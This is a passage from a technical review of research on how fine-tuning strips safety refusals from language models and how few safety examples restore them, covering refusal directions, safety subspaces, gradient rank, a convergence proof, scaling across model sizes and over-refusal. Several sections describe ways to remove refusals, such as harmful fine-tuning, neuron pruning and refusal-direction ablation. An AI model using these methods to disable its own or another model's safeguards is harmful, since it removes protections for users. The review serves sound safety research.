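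Part of this pattern may follow from the loss of refusal. The gradient of log p(refusal) tends to be small when the model already gives the refusal a high probability and large when it doesn't. Safety training should therefore lower λ and damage should raise it, whatever the mechanism. This doesn't explain the more interesting finding, that the increase is concentrated in the last layers. The team measured the increase after the damage, so the increase can't show what caused the damage. But it may help explain the quick repair, because a small change to the damaged model's last layers can now have a large effect on refusal.

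### What the damaged model still represents

Guo and colleagues looked for a surviving refusal signal with a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state at an earlier layer. This shows roughly which next word the model would favour if it stopped there. At the point where the answer begins, they computed for each layer

margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

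In a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples, the refusal score exceeds the compliance score near the output, so the model refuses. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rises through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rises earlier and further, and the refusal score never exceeds it.

The team then ran the same harmful prompt through both models, replaced the damaged model's hidden state at one layer with the undamaged model's, and ran the remaining layers. Replacing the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the original margin. The reverse replacement made the undamaged model's margin negative.

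The 96.9% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a figure near 100% would be expected wherever the damage was. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix follow the final layer, so the margin comes almost directly from the state that the team replaced. The transplants at earlier layers are more informative. They had less effect, which suggests that the damaged model's later layers can turn even a healthy state into compliance. However, the team replaced the state at only one position in the text, so the later layers could still draw on damaged states at the other positions.

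Neither experiment shows that the damaged model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because both used only harmful prompts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by comparing hidden states at two points in the prompt. At the last word of the user's instruction, the states group by whether the request is harmful, while at the end of the prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they group by whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

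Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two directions do different things by asking the model if a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though that direction makes a model refuse ordinary requests.

They also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the internal harmfulness signal barely changed. A classifier that reads this signal still worked afterward. This is the best evidence for the first premise, and it comes from fine-tuning on harmful data, which usually does more damage than fine-tuning on Alpaca.

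*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which introduces a defence for code-writing models, reports a larger change after fine-tuning on harmful data. Without the defence, fine-tuning rotated harmfulness-related directions by 54.4° on average. The probability that an answer opened with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models. With the defence, the rotation was only 20.4° and the models kept most of their refusals.

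A rotated representation can still carry the same information. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) followed OLMo 3 7B through training and found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning rotated the model's representation of moral content by about 40°, yet a simple classifier could still identify that content with 100% accuracy. The 54.4° rotation may therefore have changed how the model represents harm without removing the information. It could still keep that information from triggering refusal if later layers depend on the old direction.

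Fine-tuning may sometimes destroy the representation too. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues took three guard models, which check requests for other AI systems, and fine-tuned them on 2,000 Alpaca examples. They measured refusals on 20 harmful prompts and how well the last layer separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. They scored separation as the distance between the two groups' averages divided by their spread.

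| Guard model | Change in refusal rate | Change in separation score |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | Down to 15% | 0.62 → 0.47 |
| Granite Guardian | 85% → 0% | Down to 0.00 |

WildGuard fits the disconnection account well, since it almost stopped refusing but separated harmful from harmless prompts as clearly as before. Granite Guardian appears to contradict the account, but the whole model may have broken. Its answers after fine-tuning neither refused nor complied, and the team describes such output as off-topic and incoherent. A separation of exactly zero would also mean that harmful and harmless prompts had the same average hidden state. If the model did break, its results are weak evidence about what happens to safety in a model that still works.

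The first premise therefore seems to hold for many damaged models, but a provider can't assume it holds for all of them. In the *TRACE* experiments, one safety example failed to repair some models that had been trained on 1,000 harmful examples. Those models may have lost more than the route to refusal.

### Starting the answer with "I'm sorry"

Guo and colleagues also tried to restore refusals without changing any weights, by making each answer begin with a fixed refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", and letting the damaged model write the rest. This lowered the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version of Llama 3.1 8B with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the model must have kept that knowledge through the fine-tuning.

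Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" gives the model some information about how to continue, because text that begins with an apology often goes on to decline, and a model can learn this in pre-training. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) observes that opening words can lead even models without safety training to give safe answers. A low attack success rate after "I'm sorry" therefore doesn't prove that any effect of safety training survived.

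If the phrase worked only because of general language patterns, it should have helped both versions about equally, but it removed 59% of the harmful answers in one and 96% in the other. Something from the larger round of safety training probably survived. It could be knowledge of harm, or just a stronger habit of finishing a refusal once it has started. GPT-4o wrote the refusals for the larger set, and many of them may have begun with a similar apology.

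Guo and colleagues do not report two controls that would help to separate these possibilities. The first is to put "I'm sorry" before answers to harmless requests. A model that still detects harm should go on to help, while one that only continues the apology should refuse. The second is to try the phrase on a model with no safety training, to measure how much of the effect comes from the phrase itself.

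### How many directions the correction needs

The second premise is about the shape of the repair. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on safety examples, which gives the direction in which training first moves the weights. They then split the gradient for each weight matrix into simple patterns with singular value decomposition, the tool that DG-Hard uses to remove noise. The share of the gradient's energy in the k strongest patterns is

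energy(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

where the σs are the singular values from largest to smallest and r is the number of patterns. If they were 6, 3, 1, 1 and 1, their squares would add up to 48. The strongest pattern would hold 36/48, or 75% of the energy, and the top two would hold 94%.

The team also measured how much the gradient of one example overlaps with the average gradient over the safety set. The overlap score is 0 if their main directions are perpendicular and 1 if one set of directions lies entirely within the other.

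| Measure | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in the top 10 directions | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Energy in the top 20 directions | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Energy in the top 100 directions | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Overlap, refusal to bypass security checks | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Overlap, refusal to help "cause damage" | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

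These matrices have thousands of directions, so 20 is a tiny fraction. The high overlap suggests that training on one general refusal moves the weights in much the same directions as training on the whole set, which would explain why adding more examples helps little.

Zhang and colleagues then built a correction from only the strongest k patterns and added it to the damaged weights:

change in weights = −α · η · (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ)

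Here η is the learning rate, α sets the strength, and each uᵢvᵢᵀ is one pattern. They report that 20 patterns were enough to restore safety, as long as α was above about 0.8. This is stronger evidence than the energy figures because it shows that a correction with few directions works.

### Whether the low rank comes from safety

The weakness in this argument is that gradients can be low-rank for reasons unrelated to safety. For a single example, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one term per token:

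gradient = Σₜ δₜ xₜᵀ

where xₜ is the matrix's input at token t and δₜ is the error signal at its output. Each term is a single pattern, so an example of 40 tokens can't produce more than 40 of them. The one-example repair uses a question and answer that total 16 words. A cake recipe of the same length would also give a low-rank gradient.

Averaging over many examples removes this limit, but then it matters how similar the refusals are. In the appendix to *Safety at One Shot*, 12 of the 14 sample refusals start with "I cannot". Training a model repeatedly on nearly the same sentence should move the weights in nearly the same direction each time, whatever the sentence means. Kim and Kim's experiments with "Thank you for asking!" showed that a repeated opening can strongly affect behaviour even when it is unrelated to refusal.

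Zhang and colleagues describe safety gradients as the most concentrated, but their table covers only safety gradients. Guo and colleagues compare safety with another skill, using the Fisher matrix. The strongest direction accounts for 49% of the curvature they measured for safety and 27% for science questions. Their rank estimates are both low and differ little, at 8 for safety and 11 for science. Answers to science questions also vary much more than refusals do, so any difference could come from the repetitiveness of refusals rather than from safety itself. A fairer control would be a set of harmless questions that all receive the same stock answer.

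The correction with 20 patterns needs a similar comparison. LoRA teaches models whole tasks with low-rank updates, and Guo and colleagues used updates of rank 32. A small number of directions may therefore be enough for many changes in behaviour, including ones that need a lot of data.

Some results suggest that the repair depends on more than wording. Even a claim not to understand the question restored safety, though all it shares with a refusal is that it doesn't comply. But some refusals worked better than others, so they don't all supply exactly the same correction. Zhang and colleagues report overlap scores only for the three general examples, which also worked best.

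The second premise probably describes the repair accurately, but it doesn't show that the model stores its knowledge of safety in a few directions.

### The dispute over safety subspaces

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found no separate subspace for safety, meaning a set of directions that a provider could protect or repair without affecting other skills. This is evidence against the stronger claim, made by some researchers, that safety has its own subspace.

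They first subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and found the strongest directions in the difference. If P is the projection onto those directions and Δ is a later fine-tuning update, the update splits into two parts:

Δ = PΔ + (I − P)Δ

Researchers fine-tuned models on mathematics or harmful answers, then split each update into a part inside the supposed safety subspace and a part outside it. Keeping only the part inside preserved more of the mathematical skill than keeping random directions did, but it also preserved more of the harmfulness. Any update within this subspace seems to have a large effect.

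Next, they fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, and removed the first part of the update. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, while mathematical skill fell faster. With a defence that removes whole directions, the customer would therefore lose part of the new skill. Consistent with this, Safe LoRA cut one model's mathematics score by almost half.

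A third test compared the main directions of different updates. If safety had its own subspace, harmful training and safety training should both move the weights within it, in opposite directions. The overlap measure ignores sign, so it would still detect this. Yet the harmful update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the safety update. This appears to conflict with the claim in *Safety at One Shot* that the main safety directions are nearly opposite to the harmful gradients. However, that paper measured the gradient at the start of a short repair, while this test measured the total change from a long training run.

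The choice of data also weakens the case against a safety subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues made their own safety-trained models from BeaverTails entries labelled safe. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, such entries protected models less well than refusals did. The public chat models are also a problem because their training teaches instruction-following along with safety, and an update that mixes the two would naturally overlap with mathematics. However, Ponkshe and colleagues got the same results with a model trained for safety using only DPO, so the training method is less likely to explain them.

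Their last test compared hidden states instead of weights. The main directions of variation for two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics prompts. This appears to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found clear groups of harmful and harmless requests. But a signal can be important without varying much, so this test could easily miss it. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in OLMo 3 was among the 10% of directions with the least variation.

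Repair from a few examples requires only that a short step in some direction restores refusal before it does much harm to anything else. This can happen even if safety has no separate subspace. The dispute over whether such a subspace exists matters more for methods that edit weights by removing or projecting whole directions. IRR avoids part of the problem by selecting individual weights instead.

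### Refusal as a switch

The third premise comes from the superficial safety alignment hypothesis, which Li and Kim proposed in 2024. A model that can carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge and reasoning ability to do so. They argue that safety training only has to teach the model to choose between fulfilling and refusing the request, and give it a few stock refusals. This is much less to learn than a new subject, so a small amount of data should be enough.

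To test how much of the network is needed for safety, researchers removed small groups of neurons and input channels. Removing the 1.3% most specific to safety raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama 2 7B from 18% to 84% without a system prompt, while its average score on ordinary tasks fell only from 58.3 to 56.9. In Llama 3 8B, removing 1.4% raised the ASR from 29% to 93% and lowered the task score from 61.2 to 57.6. Safety and ordinary ability weren't completely separate, though, since removing the units classed as useful only for ordinary tasks also raised Llama 2's ASR, to 48%.

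*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported an even simpler switch, a single direction that controls refusal, in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. SPECTRA writes a similar direction into the weights. This finding is the main evidence that the switch exists in models much larger than those in most repair experiments.

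A shared refusal mechanism would explain why training on a refusal about computer security can restore refusals about bombs. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can differ between kinds of harm, while refusal directions are more consistent. If the damaged model still detects each kind of harm separately, the repair only has to fix the shared refusal mechanism.

Reblitz-Richardson's results also suggest that refusal uses only a small part of a model's representation of right and wrong. In OLMo 3, removing the refusal direction stopped the model from refusing but hardly changed its moral judgments. Refusal depended mainly on a narrow harm signal, and about three quarters of its causal input came from outside the model's representation of moral content. This causal test used 42 pairs of requests on one model. A related measurement on Llama 3.1 8B suggested that its refusals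 depend on broader moral content, so the inputs to refusal may differ between models.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies several distinct refusal directions, which produce different styles of refusal. Models also refuse for different reasons in different subjects. A repair could therefore make a model refuse again without restoring the variety of its original answers. This seems to have happened to Llama 3.1 8B's answer about pipe bombs after the one-example repair, and ASR doesn't measure that loss.

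The switch describes flat refusals well, but it is less accurate for models like GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to give partial help on borderline requests. Restoring that behaviour may take more examples, because the right response depends on how much help is safe.

### Models that never had safety training

If a repair works by reconnecting refusals that the model had already learned, it should work much less well on a model that never had safety training. Researchers could test this directly by taking two models that answer harmful requests equally often, one that lost its refusals through fine-tuning and one that never learned to refuse, and training both on the same single refusal for ten updates. If only the first model began to refuse, this would strongly support the reconnection explanation. If both did, the simpler explanation that refusal is easy to teach would be enough.

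The mixing experiments on pre-trained models nearly make this comparison. Bianchi and colleagues needed hundreds of safety examples to teach LLaMA 7B to refuse, which fits the prediction. But they mixed these with a much larger set of ordinary instructions, whereas the repairs used only refusals. Kim and Kim taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse with 256 safety examples and far less other data, which suggests that even teaching refusal for the first time doesn't take much data.

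Also, models have often learned to refuse some harmful requests before any chat training. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that pre-trained models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training seemed to strengthen an existing mechanism, and a refusal direction taken from the chat model also worked in the pre-trained one.

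LLaMA 1 7B showed the opposite pattern. Its training data predates ChatGPT, so it can't include ChatGPT's refusals, while the data for newer models may. But age doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In the much newer OLMo 3, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of only 0.155 between the refusal direction after safety training and its closest equivalent in the pre-trained model, so safety training seems to have built most of that direction.

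A pre-trained model that already refuses half of all harmful requests might respond to one safety example almost as well as a damaged chat model does. That result would still fit a broad version of the disconnection account, in which the model learned to refuse from other chatbots' answers in its pre-training data, but it would not show that the developer's own safety training had survived. The cleanest test would therefore use an older model like LLaMA 1, or a new one whose developers had removed refusals from the pre-training data.

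## Whether larger models need less safety data

No published study seems to have measured how much safety data models of different sizes need for recovery under the same conditions. The closest experiment repaired three sizes of Llama 2, but a single safety example was enough for all three, so the test was too easy to reveal a trend. Other studies gave models of different sizes the same safety data, and the larger models usually refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. Most of those models had never lost any safety training, though, so these results are only indirect evidence about repair. The evidence on safety data covers models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed.

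### Three possible answers

Let K(N) be the number of safety examples needed to restore a damaged model with N parameters. A simple way to describe how it might change with size is

K(N) ∝ N^(−a)

Larger models need less safety data than smaller ones if a is positive, the same amount if a is zero, and more if a is negative.

The amount of safety data needed could fall with model size, because larger models usually learn more from each example and a few refusals might generalise further. It could stay constant if the repair only has to restore a simple mechanism that works the same way at every size. Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion parameters. The amount could also rise, because a model that learns more from refusals may also learn more from harmful examples. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025) also reports that larger models rebound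 more strongly towards their pre-training behaviour.

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues saw similar patterns in LLaMA 7B and 13B but said they didn't know whether the number of safety examples needed to bring harmfulness below a given threshold stays constant as models grow.

Their experiment could easily have missed a trend. If a is 0.5 and the 7B model needs 500 examples, the 13B model would need about 367 and a 70B model about 158. The team tested 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 examples, so the 7B and 13B models would both have failed at 300 and passed at 500. They would have needed a much larger model or more closely spaced amounts to see the difference.

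### One example at three sizes

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of model sizes. They damaged Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters with 100 harmful examples each, then applied their one-example repair. The repair training converged within ten epochs at all three sizes, and also for versions of the 7B model damaged with 10, 100 and 1,000 harmful examples. They conclude that convergence doesn't depend on model size or on the amount of harmful data.

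One example was enough to repair both the 7B and the 70B model. This is good evidence that the amount of data needed does not rise steeply with model size, at least for this family and this amount of damage. The repair of GPT-4.1 with ten examples is further evidence.

The result can't show that larger models need less data, because no repair can use fewer than one example. If one example is enough for the 7B model, the 70B model will look the same even if it could have recovered with much less training. The number of updates could still show a trend. For example, the small model might need nine updates and the large one three, but "within ten epochs" doesn't distinguish between them.

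"Convergence" is also a weaker result than recovery. The paper's tables of attack success rates (ASRs) cover only the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and GPT-4.1.

Testing a harder repair would be more informative. In the *TRACE* experiments, one safety example had almost no effect on an 8B and a 9B model trained on 1,000 harmful examples. If one example restored safety in a 70B model with equally severe damage, that would be evidence that larger models need less safety data.

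### What the convergence theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues support their claim about model size with a theorem that the number of training steps doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Let L be the loss on the safety data, L* the lowest value it can reach, and g the gradient of L. The theorem holds under three conditions.

The first is that the loss surface curves strongly in only a few directions. Around each step, a matrix H must bound the curvature, its largest eigenvalue can be at most ℓ, and its effective rank can be at most r:

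effective rank = (sum of the eigenvalues of H) / (largest eigenvalue of H)

If the eigenvalues were 10, 5, 3 and 2, followed by thousands of zeros, the effective rank would be 20/10, or 2, however many weights the model had.

The second is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to stay large while the loss is far from its minimum:

½‖g‖² ≥ μ · (L − L*)

This rules out flat regions where training could stall. The last condition is that the step size η is at most 1/(ℓr). Each step of gradient descent then reduces the remaining gap by at least a fixed fraction:

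L_new − L* ≤ (1 − μη) · (L_old − L*)

If the loss starts at L₀, the number of steps needed to bring the gap below ε is at most of the order of

r · (ℓ/μ) · log( (L₀ − L*)/ε )

The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula. However, the proof doesn't need the low-rank assumption to reach that conclusion. It starts by bounding the loss after one step:

L_new ≤ L_old − η‖g‖² + ½η² · gᵀHg

The team then introduces r by replacing gᵀHg with the larger quantity ℓr‖g‖². But gᵀHg can't exceed ℓ‖g‖², because ℓ is the largest eigenvalue. With this tighter bound, r drops out and the number of steps is on the order of (ℓ/μ) · log((L₀ − L*)/ε). This is the standard result for gradient descent under the same condition. It applies equally to learning other material, such as SQL or recipes, so the theorem doesn't show anything special about safety.

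The team adapted the assumption from Malladi and colleagues (2023), who studied training that estimates gradients by randomly changing the weights. A factor like r matters in that kind of training because most random changes point in unhelpful directions. Ordinary fine-tuning instead computes the gradient exactly for each batch.

Size could still affect the result through the other quantities, since a larger model might have a different ℓ, μ or starting loss. The paper doesn't measure any of these across sizes. Its measurements of gradient concentration cover only 7B and 8B models, and they describe gradients rather than curvature.

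The bound is also too loose to predict a repair in ten updates. With invented values of r = 20 and ℓ/μ = 10, reducing the gap to a hundredth of its starting size could take 20 × 10 × 4.6, or about 920 updates. The version of the bound without r gives about 46 updates.

More importantly, the theorem covers updates on the training loss, not the number of examples a model needs. A model could learn to give the training refusal with near certainty and still explain how to build a bomb in response to a new request. Only tests on new requests can show whether the refusal generalises.

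### The same 200 safety examples at many sizes

The broadest comparison across sizes uses pre-trained models, which have no safety training to restore. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 of them, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,800 Alpaca examples and 200 safety examples. They aimed to reduce over-refusal by training models to explain a request before refusing it, but they also trained each model on refusals without the explanation. The table shows how often the smallest and largest models in each family complied after the training without explanations. OR-Bench is a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

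| Family | Sizes compared (billions) | Harmful, XSTest (%) | Harmless, XSTest (%) | Harmless, OR-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 2 and 7 | 10 and 2 | 74 and 71 | 68 and 64 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 and 9 | 17 and 4 | 89 and 85 | 71 and 64 |
| Llama 1 | 7 and 13 | 1 and 0 | 69 and 66 | 48 and 26 |
| Llama 2 | 7 and 70 | 2 and 0 | 74 and 64 | 74 and 46 |
| Llama 3 | 8 and 70 | 2 and 1 | 79 and 72 | 43 and 33 |
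| Llama 3.1 | 8 and 70 | 1 and 0 | 78 and 67 | 53 and 29 |
| Falcon | 7 and 40 | 5 and 1 | 69 and 72 | 61 and 25 |

In all seven families, the larger model complied with fewer of the 200 harmful XSTest prompts. Several of these differences are tiny (one percentage point is two prompts), and on a second harmful set the larger model did better in only five families. The larger models also complied with fewer harmless OR-Bench prompts in every family, often by a wide margin. The same 200 safety examples seem to have made larger models more likely to refuse in general, without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

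If this carries over to damaged models, a larger model might need fewer examples to bring its attack success rate back down, but it might also start over-refusing sooner. The experiment can't confirm this because it included no versions of the models trained without safety data, so some of the larger models may have been more inclined to refuse from the start.

The explanations reduced over-refusal at every model size. They came either from the model itself or from GPT-4, and GPT-4's usually worked better. With them, Llama 2 70B complied with 96% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 64%, and the 7B version complied with 92%, up from 74%.

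Si and colleagues' full results only partly support their conclusion that larger models refuse fewer harmless requests after this training. With GPT-4's explanations, the larger model improved more on XSTest in six of the seven families, partly because it usually had more false refusals to begin with. But it ended up with the higher compliance rate in only two families, Gemma 1 and Llama 2. On OR-Bench, the smallest model still complied more often in every family. The difference was large for Llama 3.1, where the 8B model complied with 68% of the prompts and the 70B model with 46%.

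### A thousand examples for reasoning models

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, ran a similar comparison on reasoning models. They fine-tuned five models on 1,000 safety examples. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had trained all of them to imitate the reasoning of its larger model R1. Each example contains a harmful request, a chain of reasoning about the relevant safety policy, and an answer. To build the dataset, they started with about 41,000 requests, had R1 write the reasoning and answers, and kept only examples that GPT-4o gave full marks on three criteria. They then reduced these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of topics and sources.

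They trained all the weights for five epochs at the same default learning rate. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over four test sets, for three of the models.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Fall (points) | Share of unsafe answers removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 64.2 | 9.7 | 54.5 | 85 |
| Qwen 7B | 54.6 | 6.7 | 47.9 | 88 |
| Llama 8B | 44.3 | 5.4 | 38.9 | 88 |

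The effect of size depends on the measure. Among the three models compared, the smallest had the largest fall in percentage points, the share of unsafe answers removed was about the same for all, and the larger models ended up safest. The average fall across all five models was 40 points, so the other two, the 14B and 32B models, must have averaged about 29. Their smaller fall doesn't mean that they learned less from the data, since the 14B model gave only 35.5% unsafe answers to begin with and had less room to improve.

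The same training lowered average reasoning scores by 1.2 points in the 1.5B model, 3.0 in the 7B and 1.1 in the 8B. The average loss across all five models was 1.1 points, so the two largest lost almost nothing on average. Larger models may therefore tolerate this training better, but two models are too few to be sure.

These results resemble restoration because each reasoning model was much less safe than the standard chat model of the same size before the training, and safer than it afterward. The chat models gave between 15% and 19.3% unsafe answers in the three cases above. But DeepSeek built its reasoning models from pre-trained models, not from the chat versions, so they never had the chat versions' safety training to lose. The chat models are still a useful comparison.

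Wang and colleagues used 1,000 examples at every size, so their main results don't show how few would have been enough. On StrongReject, one of the four test sets, the 1.5B, 7B and 8B models gave safe answers 93.3%, 99.0% and 100% of the time after training. The 7B and 8B models had almost no room left to improve, so they might have done just as well with far fewer examples. The one-example repair can't show whether larger models need less data either, because one example is already the minimum.

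### Adding safety to intact models

The largest pair of models in these comparisons started with their safety training intact. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) tried to make the safety-trained versions of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B) refuse harmful requests written in disguised or misleading ways. Their dataset, Egida, combines 2,949 harmful requests with different disguises. For each model, they paired its own unsafe answers with safe answers from another model, then trained it on these pairs with DPO. They tested the models on topics and disguises that were not in the training data.

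Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in Qwen2.5 7B, which kept improving steadily with more data. On the two hardest test sets, the larger models started out considerably safer. During training, however, model family mattered more than size. After 1,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than Qwen2.5 72B, which is nine times as large.

An intact model already refuses ordinary harmful requests and has to learn to refuse disguised ones, which may require many different examples. A damaged model may only have to start using refusals it learned earlier. This could explain why Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend at least thousands of examples, while Zhang and colleagues often needed only one. A provider therefore can't use the Egida results to estimate how much data a damaged 70B model would need.

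The over-refusal results are more relevant to repair. Llama 3.1 70B began to refuse many more harmless OR-Bench prompts after about 2,000 pairs, and with nearly 4,000 it refused more than 20% of them. The other three models stayed fairly stable over this range. Two of them were later trained on much larger datasets, which added requests from other sources. Llama 3.1 8B eventually showed the same problem. With 50,000 pairs, it refused up to 35% of the prompts in the main set and 70% in a harder set. Qwen2.5 72B stayed stable even with 100,000 pairs.

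In *Think Before Refusal*, Llama 3.1 70B became too strict on much less data than the smaller Llama model, which fits the idea that larger models need less safety data. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 72B is slightly larger and didn't become too strict on so little data. Llama 3.1 70B was also the safest of the four models after training, so it may respond more strongly to safety data of any kind.

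Besides over-refusing, the 70B model did much worse on a test that compares its written answers with the correct ones word by word. It kept its score on multiple-choice tests, so its knowledge seems to have survived even though the way it wrote answers changed. A provider who checked only multiple-choice scores would have missed this change.

Even if models of every size needed the same number of examples, larger models would still cost more to repair. The longest of the main Egida training runs cost about $3 for the smaller models and $20 for the larger ones. Both are cheap, but the difference would add up for someone who maintains hundreds of fine-tuned copies.

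### Unequal damage and different originals

A fair comparison of repairs across sizes needs models with comparable damage. Giving each model the same harmful data doesn't guarantee this, and neither does matching their attack success rates (ASRs), because models with similar ASRs can be damaged to very different depths. Size also offers little protection against a determined attack. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on ten harmful examples raised the ASR of Gemma 2 2B above 70% and caused a severe loss of refusals in a 14B Qwen model.

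Some kinds of training do more damage to larger models. For example, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that emergent misalignment grows with size in models with up to 671 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can show the opposite pattern. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned two Llama models (1B and 8B) and two Qwen3 models (4B and 8B) on five harmless datasets. Harmfulness usually rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the fifth epoch, only Llama 1B was more harmful on average than before fine-tuning. The two 8B models had roughly returned to their original levels, and Qwen3 4B, which had started with a high rate, had become safer. The damage therefore depends on when training stops as well as on model size.

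The same experiments tested one repair, the projection method Safe LoRA, on models of different sizes. After training on BoolQ, Llama 1B gave 17.1% harmful answers, up from 9.4%, and the safest repaired version gave 12.8%. For Llama 8B, the rates were 5.1% originally, 7.8% after training and 7.1% after the repair. The repair reversed 0.57 of the increase for the 1B model and 0.25 for the 8B model. The smaller model therefore seems to have recovered better, but the 8B model's increase was so small that its figure is unreliable, and after training on mathematics the repair brought both models well below their original rates. Safe LoRA uses no safety examples, so these results don't show how much safety data a model needs.

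Whether unequal damage is a problem depends on what the comparison is for. A provider who wants to know whether customers should choose a 7B or a 70B model should fine-tune both on the same customer data, because any difference in damage matters to that choice. A researcher testing whether larger models relearn refusal more easily has to start with equally damaged models. Otherwise, a large model might need more examples just because it was damaged more.

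The original models also differed in safety. In *Safety at One Shot*, the original Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B answered many more of the harmful requests than the original Llama 3.1 8B did. These models are nearly the same size, so a comparison between a small Qwen and a large Llama would mostly measure the difference between their developers' safety training. The choice of test can also change whether a model counts as recovered. After training on mathematics, Llama 8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly harmful BeaverTails requests.

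### Learning rates and LoRA ranks

The same learning rate can train a larger model more strongly. Common optimisers move each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, so if the weight changes all push the output in the same direction, doubling the number of inputs roughly doubles the change in the output. Llama 2's hidden states have 4,096 numbers in the 7B model and 8,192 in the 70B model. Zhang and colleagues report one learning rate for all their repairs, so each update may have changed the 70B model's behaviour more, which could partly explain its quick convergence.

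Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used different settings for their small and large models, which makes them harder to compare, but the differences partly cancel out. The table shows one pass over 2,000 preference pairs.

| Models | Batch size | Updates | Learning rate | Updates × learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B and 8B | 8 | 250 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 70B and 72B | 64 | About 31 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

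By this rough measure, the large models received only about 25% more training. The real difference is probably larger, because updates based on 64 pairs point in more similar directions than updates based on eight, so they cancel out less, and wider layers amplify the effect. The stronger training may have contributed to the over-refusal in Llama 3.1 70B, but it can't fully explain it, because Qwen2.5 72B had the same settings.

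LoRA also complicates comparisons between model sizes, because the same rank trains a smaller share of a larger model. Bianchi and colleagues used rank 4 on two matrices per layer for both LLaMA models, which gives about 2.1 million trainable parameters in the 7B model (0.031% of the total) and 3.3 million in the 13B model (0.025%). This difference is small, but experiments by Guo and colleagues showed that the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning can matter a great deal. Because full fine-tuning of a 70B model needs so much memory, it is tempting to use LoRA for large models and full fine-tuning for small ones. A study that did this could find a large effect of size that came entirely from the training method.

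Vishnubhotla and colleagues dealt with this by training each model with two LoRA ranks, 16 and 64, and two choices of layers, then averaging the results. They also recommend choosing the settings that perform best on the customer's task. This makes the comparison more realistic, since a customer would normally tune each model separately.

### Judges that misread broken answers

A judge can make small models look less safe than they are. Some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, began answering everything, including harmful requests, with a single letter. A reply of "C" to a question about making a weapon doesn't help an attacker, but Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, labelled many such answers from Qwen3 4B as unsafe.

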